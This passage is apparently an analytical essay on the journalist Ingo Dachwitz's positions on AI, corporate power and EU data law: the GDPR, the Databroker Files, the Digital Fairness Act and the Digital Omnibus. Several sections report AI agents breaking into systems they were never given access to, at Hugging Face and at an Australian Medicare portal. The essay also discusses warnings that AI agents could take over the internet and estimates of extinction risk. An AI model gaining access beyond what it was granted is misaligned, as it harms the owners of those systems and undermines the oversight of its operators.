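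In this passage, the authors change the subject without settling the question. They obviously find the dream and the nightmare overblown, but they don't argue that loss of control is impossible or that nobody should study it. As far as his published work shows, the difference between Dachwitz and the researchers who warn of extinction is therefore one of emphasis. He writes about people he can interview, which excludes the victims of a future catastrophe.

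### Two guests who reject AI

Aline Blankertz and Malte Engeler, guests on his podcast in October 2026, took a more radical position. Dachwitz introduces the episode by listing AI hype, authoritarian technology billionaires and exploitative platforms in housing and health care. His guests blame these problems on capitalism and a blind faith in technology. They call for resistance to certain technologies and want to bring platforms into social ownership. They also criticise widespread ideas in the digital-rights movement. Dachwitz calls this criticism "solidarisch", meaning it comes from an ally. The word suggests sympathy with his guests, but not that he agrees with them.

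Engeler (2026) had set out his own view that summer in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an essay for taz. He calls AI incompatible with free and emancipated societies and says that this is its purpose, not a design flaw. He recommends the Luddites as a model for today's left. The Luddites were organised workers in early 19th-century Britain who destroyed machines to protest against the capitalist use of new looms.

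Dachwitz's writing with Hilbig is milder. In the *Blätter* essay they wonder whether global capitalism allows any solution to the damage from mining, which is close to what his guests believe. But they conclude that digitalisation could drive real change for Europe and the Global South if the EU agreed to fair partnerships and somebody paid for cleaner mining, a possibility Engeler wouldn't accept for AI.

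### Spielkamp on the companies' warnings

Dachwitz leaves open the link between extinction and corporate power. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated decisions, addresses it in a guest commentary that netzpolitik.org published on 14 September 2026. He was responding to the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development and warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei.

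In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Natural Event, 2026), Spielkamp objects that such warnings present AI as something that happens to humanity. He relies on Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who argues that hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement all require computing power, energy, money and access rights, and that people grant all of these. An agent with wide powers and no supervision is therefore a failure of management. OpenAI, for example, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Spielkamp thinks that Altman and his staff should have to fear prison for it. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have brought the world close to disaster several times. Nobody held the weapons responsible, and people tried to build controls instead.

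Spielkamp accepts that current systems act more autonomously than older ones and that this has increased the risk of damage. A year earlier, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions weaken the governance of AI.

Dachwitz's colleague Tomas Rudl made a similar argument on 30 September in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026), a commentary on the companies' appearance before the UN Security Council. He wrote that we should start taking the companies' warnings seriously, but not take them at their word. Neither commentary is evidence of what Dachwitz thinks.

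Dignum's argument has a gap. Hugging Face presumably gave OpenAI's agent no permission to enter its systems. People gave the agent computing power and tools, and it used them to get access that nobody had granted. OpenAI is still responsible, as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, but knowing whom to punish doesn't tell us how to prevent the next case.

### What a theory of power misses

Dachwitz's approach, which is based on corporate power, fits much of a 2026 case in Australia very well. Information Age reported that November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that an OpenAI agent had breached a government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. A foreign company ran the AI system, and nobody told the government about the breach of its own portal until September, about three months later. The prime minister called the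 direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

His approach doesn't explain why the agent broke in. When Sama pays low wages or a mine operator cuts spending on safety, somebody profits from the harm. Presumably nobody at OpenAI profited from this breach or wanted it. To explain it, researchers have to study how training produces behaviour nobody asked for, and they would face the same problem in a public laboratory or a cooperative.

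The book contains two early cases of this kind. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and had to switch it off after 16 hours because it was praising Hitler. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona because its software did not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. Dachwitz and Hilbig use both cases to show how much human work such systems need. That is a fair point, but they don't explore how the machines also failed in ways their makers had not foreseen.

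The approach is even less useful for understanding the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), puts that risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* of September 2026. This is a personal estimate, and he considers current models low-risk. Asking who profits and who is harmed can explain why companies take such a risk, since investors reward speed. It helps less with the danger itself, because extinction would kill the owners along with everyone else, and the AI that caused it could just as well come from a state laboratory. Splitting up the companies might even increase the danger if more competitors then raced each other.

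Spielkamp's suspicion that the warnings serve the companies is reasonable. In *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, Lagozinski (2026) reported for taz that experts also saw no altruism in the calls to slow down. Hubinger works for a company whose products sound more powerful when people fear them. But the companies' interests don't explain the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who, according to the same newsletter, resigned from Anthropic that September. Coxon warned both that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

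If Hubinger is even roughly right, it matters a great deal which harms are given priority. Dachwitz and Hilbig choose theirs by how unjust they are, and by that standard there is a strong case for putting the workers in Nairobi in the opening chapter. A one-in-ten chance that everybody dies would be a much larger harm, though not a more unjust one, and Dachwitz does not seem to have written about how to weigh the size of a harm against its injustice.

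## Why he wants enforceable law and not voluntary promises

Dachwitz wants binding law, but he has written little about the main alternative, self-regulation. Under self-regulation, companies set their own rules, such as voluntary commitments and industry codes, and face no legal penalty for breaking them. His distrust of such promises shows mostly in his writing about companies that break the law.

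### Promises without penalties

In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the AI Act, news emerged of a position paper by Germany, France and Italy. Ashkar and Schroeder write in *Das Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz der Europäischen Union* that the three governments reportedly wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and to put foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, under "mandatory self-regulation".

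Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, backed the plan, but it failed. Bitkom had argued that a model's size does not show how risky it is, that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent what others do with the model, and that the stricter rules under discussion could drive companies and experts abroad. In January 2024 the law professor Philipp Hacker told journalists that the final text contained minimum rules for foundation models and was better than no law, according to the Science Media Center's *Transkript AI Act Endspurt* (2024).

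Self-regulation has since returned in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump and about two dozen tech industry representatives signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", under which the companies largely supervise themselves. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's commentary *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026), Jasmin Ehbauer and Markus Beckedahl, the founder of netzpolitik.org, pointed out that the accord is not binding.

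Dachwitz does not appear to have published a signed text on either plan. The closest he comes is a commentary of 19 November 2025, reprinted by FIfF, in which he writes that Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers, still refuses to comply with the GDPR. He argues that Meta and Google factor in the fines, because a few billion means little to a company with an annual profit of 100 billion dollars. If fines don't make these companies comply, a promise they can break without a fine should restrain them even less. Dachwitz doesn't draw this conclusion himself, but it follows easily from what he writes.

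His figures suggest a different weakness from the one he names, though. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about 100 billion dollars in 2024 on revenue of about 350 billion. The GDPR's maximum fine, 4 percent of revenue, would have been 14 billion dollars, or a seventh of the profit. The law therefore permits fines that would hurt, but the authorities have to be willing to impose them. He also writes that the Commission imposes the fines, but under the GDPR national authorities do.

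He also hasn't answered Bitkom's point that a developer cannot foresee every use of a model. The point is correct, but the developer knows the model better than its customers do, so leaving all the duties to customers would not work well.

Online advertising provides better evidence against voluntary promises. The Commission asked Big Tech companies to sign a "cookie pledge" that would have given people a real choice about tracking. Armangau (2024) reported in the Euronews article *Commission's data cookie pledge crumbles* that the initiative had attracted little support.

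### What the location data revealed

The Databroker Files are Dachwitz's main evidence that a binding law can fail too. Apps collect location records for advertising, and brokers sell these records on the open market. The records carry a mobile advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone.

According to heise online's *Trade in location data as a security risk*, reporters from netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk first obtained 3.6 billion location records from an American broker, presumably from several million people in Germany. The team worked with newspapers such as Le Monde and L'Echo on the later investigation into EU staff. Brokers gave them the data for it as free samples, the most recent from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. The overview page *Databroker Files* puts the number of records at 278 million.

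The records contained no names, but the advertising ID stays the same from one record to the next, so the reporters could join the points into a profile of one phone's movements. A phone that is at a private address at night and in a Commission building during working hours probably belongs to an official who lives at that address. In an explainer that FIfF also reprinted, Dachwitz and Daniel Leisegang write that the team identified senior EU staff this way, using simple means. The Commission tightened its guidelines, and members of the European Parliament demanded consequences.

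The same data also puts people other than officials at risk. In a 2026 talk, Dachwitz described how it could help stalkers, reveal trips to abortion clinics and expose journalists' sources, according to a report by the German data protection association DVD (2026). He also mentioned a pastor who was outed through such data.

These findings leave little doubt that the trade exists despite the GDPR, but they show less clearly why. In his 2025 commentary, Dachwitz blames slow enforcement above all, but also the text of the law. The explainer he wrote with Leisegang describes one of the flaws. Companies may legally track people online only with their free and informed consent, but cookie banners often offer no real choice and explain little, and tracking companies treat one click as permission to sort people into categories and pass their data to brokers.

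### The "Digital Advertising Act"

The European Commission paid for research that supports much of this criticism. According to the abstract of its *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), the online advertising market harms advertisers, publishers and citizens, and the growing use of AI could make this worse. The Digital Markets Act has brought only piecemeal improvements in transparency. Advertisers still can't tell well enough whether their money goes to fraudsters or people who spread disinformation. The Digital Services Act has not yet made clear how well the large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems.

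In a news report of 10 November, *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*, Dachwitz (2026) presented the study as proof that EU tech regulation fails on online advertising. His claim is blunter than the study's abstract, which describes gaps that new rules could fill.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act the next day. In his commentary *Eine verpasste Chance*, Dachwitz notes that the proposal includes rules against addictive and manipulative design, better protection from subscription traps and from the financial exploitation of young gamers, and a wider ban on targeting advertising at minors. But it leaves out what he considers the biggest problem in digital consumer protection, the advertising industry's misuse of data.

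He gives several reasons for calling it the biggest. Detailed profiles are a perfect tool for anyone who wants to manipulate people, from scammers to political populists. The data leaks to brokers and, through them, to spies, and a recent investigation showed that attackers can use advertisements to infect phones with spyware. Advertising is also the main income of many American tech companies that, in his words, ignore European rules in alliance with the White House. He also cites the study's finding that advertisers and publishers suffer too because they depend on middlemen such as Google and Meta. If that is right, some businesses would support a stricter law, which makes this his most politically useful argument.

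The "Digital Advertising Act" he hopes for would presumably deal with invasive tracking and the uncontrolled data trade. He refers to the study's many proposals, which include updates to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but he doesn't say which he would adopt, or whether he wants to ban advertising based on personal profiles or only restrict it. A ban would be easier to enforce, since authorities wouldn't have to check whether millions of clicks amounted to valid consent. It would also cost some publishers money, but he doesn't discuss how much.

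His colleague Sebastian Meineck was equally disappointed in the proposal. In his 2 December analysis, *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) calls it a slacker of a law that is too lenient on addictive design and personalised advertising.

The advertising industry finds the same proposal too strict. Medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the industry association IAB Austria wants authorities to enforce and evaluate the existing laws first. The association also objects to restricting personalised advertising by criteria such as "emotional distress", because a company would have to monitor people's feelings to know when the restriction applied, which requires the sensitive data that the GDPR protects. This is a good objection to that kind of rule, but not to a law that stops companies from collecting the profiles.

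Dachwitz has a harder time dismissing the demand for enforcement, because he too thinks enforcement is the main problem. In October 2026 he reported a success for the existing law. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, imposed its highest ever data protection fine on Microsoft's subsidiary Xandr, which had passed sensitive data about users of the gay dating app Grindr to many other advertising companies. But IAB Austria also wants to strengthen self-regulation, and mentions the industry's own system for recording consent, the Transparency and Consent Framework, as an existing standard. The Belgian data protection authority found in 2022 that this system breached the GDPR.

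### The Digital Omnibus

While Dachwitz waits for a new law, the EU is loosening the ones it has. On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend several laws at once. One part covers the AI Act, and another, the data omnibus, covers the GDPR and other data rules. The Commission wanted to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive, and promised to protect fundamental rights in full.

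In a commentary published the same day, Dachwitz accuses the Commission of tearing down rights while calling it simplification. He compares its language to Orwell's Newspeak and to that of Trump and Putin. This is exaggerated, since Parliament and the member states could still change the proposal. He also objects to the procedure, because omnibus laws are meant for technical changes and the Commission had said only weeks earlier that it would leave reform of the GDPR to a separate review in 2026. He does welcome the plans to merge four laws on data use into one and to let companies report security incidents to a single office.

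Member states and Parliament reached a provisional deal on the AI part after nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026), and the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The December 2027 date, originally 2 August 2026, applies to systems used in hiring, migration control and biometric surveillance.

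Dachwitz and Leisegang wrote in their explainer that the Commission obviously wanted to give European AI companies time to catch up. They also reported the official reason from the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, that the technical standards were not ready. That is a fair reason for some delay, since companies need to know how to comply with the law. The delay also means people who apply for jobs through such systems must wait 16 months longer for protection.

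The data omnibus is still under negotiation. Dachwitz considers its new definition of personal data the most far-reaching change. Under the Commission's draft, pseudonymised data, which contains a code instead of a name, would no longer count as personal for a company that probably cannot identify the people in it. The Commission relied on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, but critics say the draft goes far beyond it.

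The Databroker Files explain why this worries him. The brokers' records contained only advertising IDs, but the reporters still identified the officials behind them. A broker could claim that it cannot identify anybody, treat the data as outside the GDPR, and sell it to a buyer who can. The data protection organisation noyb compared the idea to a gun law that applies only if the owner volunteers that he plans to shoot someone.

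Companies could also reject requests for access to data as "abusive" if people make them for reasons other than data protection. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Muna Turki covered for netzpolitik.org in November 2026, this reform would probably weaken employees' rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used data access requests to defend their rights as workers.

One proposal would help users by letting their browsers send websites a signal that accepts or refuses tracking, which most sites would have to obey. In 2025 Dachwitz called the plans against cookie banners half-baked, mainly because media companies would be exempt. By June 2026 he reported that the plans could rid Europe of the banners, but that Germany and Google opposed them and that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to delete the provision after intensive lobbying.

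Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 35 million euros in 2025 to influence EU tech rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that is critical of corporations. This is a problem for anyone who puts their hope in legislation, because a company that ignores a law can also spend money lobbying to change it.

### Reform, but whose?

Industry associations have a serious case for simpler law. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der EU-Kommission des Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW), which represents companies with data-driven business models, calls the omnibus a necessary update. The association wants data protection to depend more on risk. Bitkom demands drastic cuts to bureaucracy and, together with the car industry's association, a fundamental revision of the GDPR.

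Dachwitz agrees that the GDPR needs reform. In his view, small firms, clubs and bloggers feel overwhelmed by it, while big companies have it easy. He would like real simplification for the smaller groups and more pressure on the big companies. He cites noyb's assessment that the omnibus would do roughly the opposite, helping Big Tech most and leaving most others with more legal uncertainty.

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who chairs noyb and brought down two transatlantic data agreements in court, holds a similar view. He told Dachwitz (2025), in *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher als dem Rest der EU*, that he belongs to a very small camp that wants to reform the GDPR properly, while others want to leave it alone or gut it. He argued that lawmakers have little room to cut people's rights because Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already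 lists many of them. He also blamed the law's bad reputation in Germany on a compliance industry that needs new "problems" to survive, and said that Austria and Scandinavia manage to digitalise under the same rules.

These are Schrems's answers, but Dachwitz took a similar position in his own commentary a month earlier. They may differ on who should enforce the law. According to the interview's introduction, Schrems no longer has any hope in the supervisory authorities, and noyb puts pressure on both companies and authorities. If Schrems is right, the stricter law Dachwitz wants will achieve little unless citizens and organisations can also take companies to court.

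### Training AI without asking

The GDPR bears most directly on AI in the question of whether companies may train models on personal data without consent. Meta and LinkedIn have done so, citing legitimate interest and letting users object. Dachwitz and Leisegang complain that the companies made objecting as awkward as possible. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order against this kind of training and lost.

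The test for legitimate interest requires a company to have a legitimate purpose, to need the data for it, and to weigh its interest against people's rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepts that AI training can pass this test. Dachwitz acknowledges this in his news report of 21 September, *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* (2026), but adds that lawyers dispute whether the weighing would always favour the companies. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor he cites, argues that it can't, because nobody can tell what happens to the data inside an AI system or where it will turn up again.

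The Commission's draft of November 2025 would have written the companies' interpretation into law. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, deleted the proposal. Ireland then took the chair and restored it in a compromise text of 3 September, which Politico leaked. This text would generally treat training as a legitimate interest. Germany had pushed for the rule, arguing that it could help European AI companies.

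Schrems called it "digital expropriation". He said it would open Europeans' data to global corporations and, because the article covers AI for any purpose, could even allow training AI for disinformation or killer drones. Dachwitz quoted the phrase "digital expropriation" in his headline. In his 2025 commentary, he had called the Commission's version "a kind of free pass" for AI companies.

Whether it is a free pass depends on how much of the test remains. If a law only declares AI training a legitimate purpose, authorities can still object that a company doesn't need the data or that people's rights outweigh its interest. noyb fears that the Irish text would also end this case-by-case weighing. That would be a much bigger change, because a company could then train on data about children or patients without having to show that its interest outweighs theirs.

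Dachwitz replies to the German government that American companies dominate the AI market and would benefit most from weaker data protection. He notes that the Commission, when journalists asked, could not explain how it would help European firms catch up. This argument is convincing but incomplete. The rule gives Meta the same freedom as a start-up in Paris, and Meta has far more data. But requiring consent could favour Meta too, because it can ask its billions of users with a pop-up, while a start-up that trains on public web pages has no practical way to ask the people mentioned there. Dachwitz doesn't address this. A rule that eased the duties of small developers and kept strict ones for the largest would fit his general position better than requiring every developer to get consent.

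On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position. It would make AI training with personal data easier and weaken data protection, as his colleague Tomas Rudl reported in an article listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Parliament must also agree before the position can become law, and earlier that month another colleague, Anna Ströbele Romero, reported that Parliament's political camps were still far apart.
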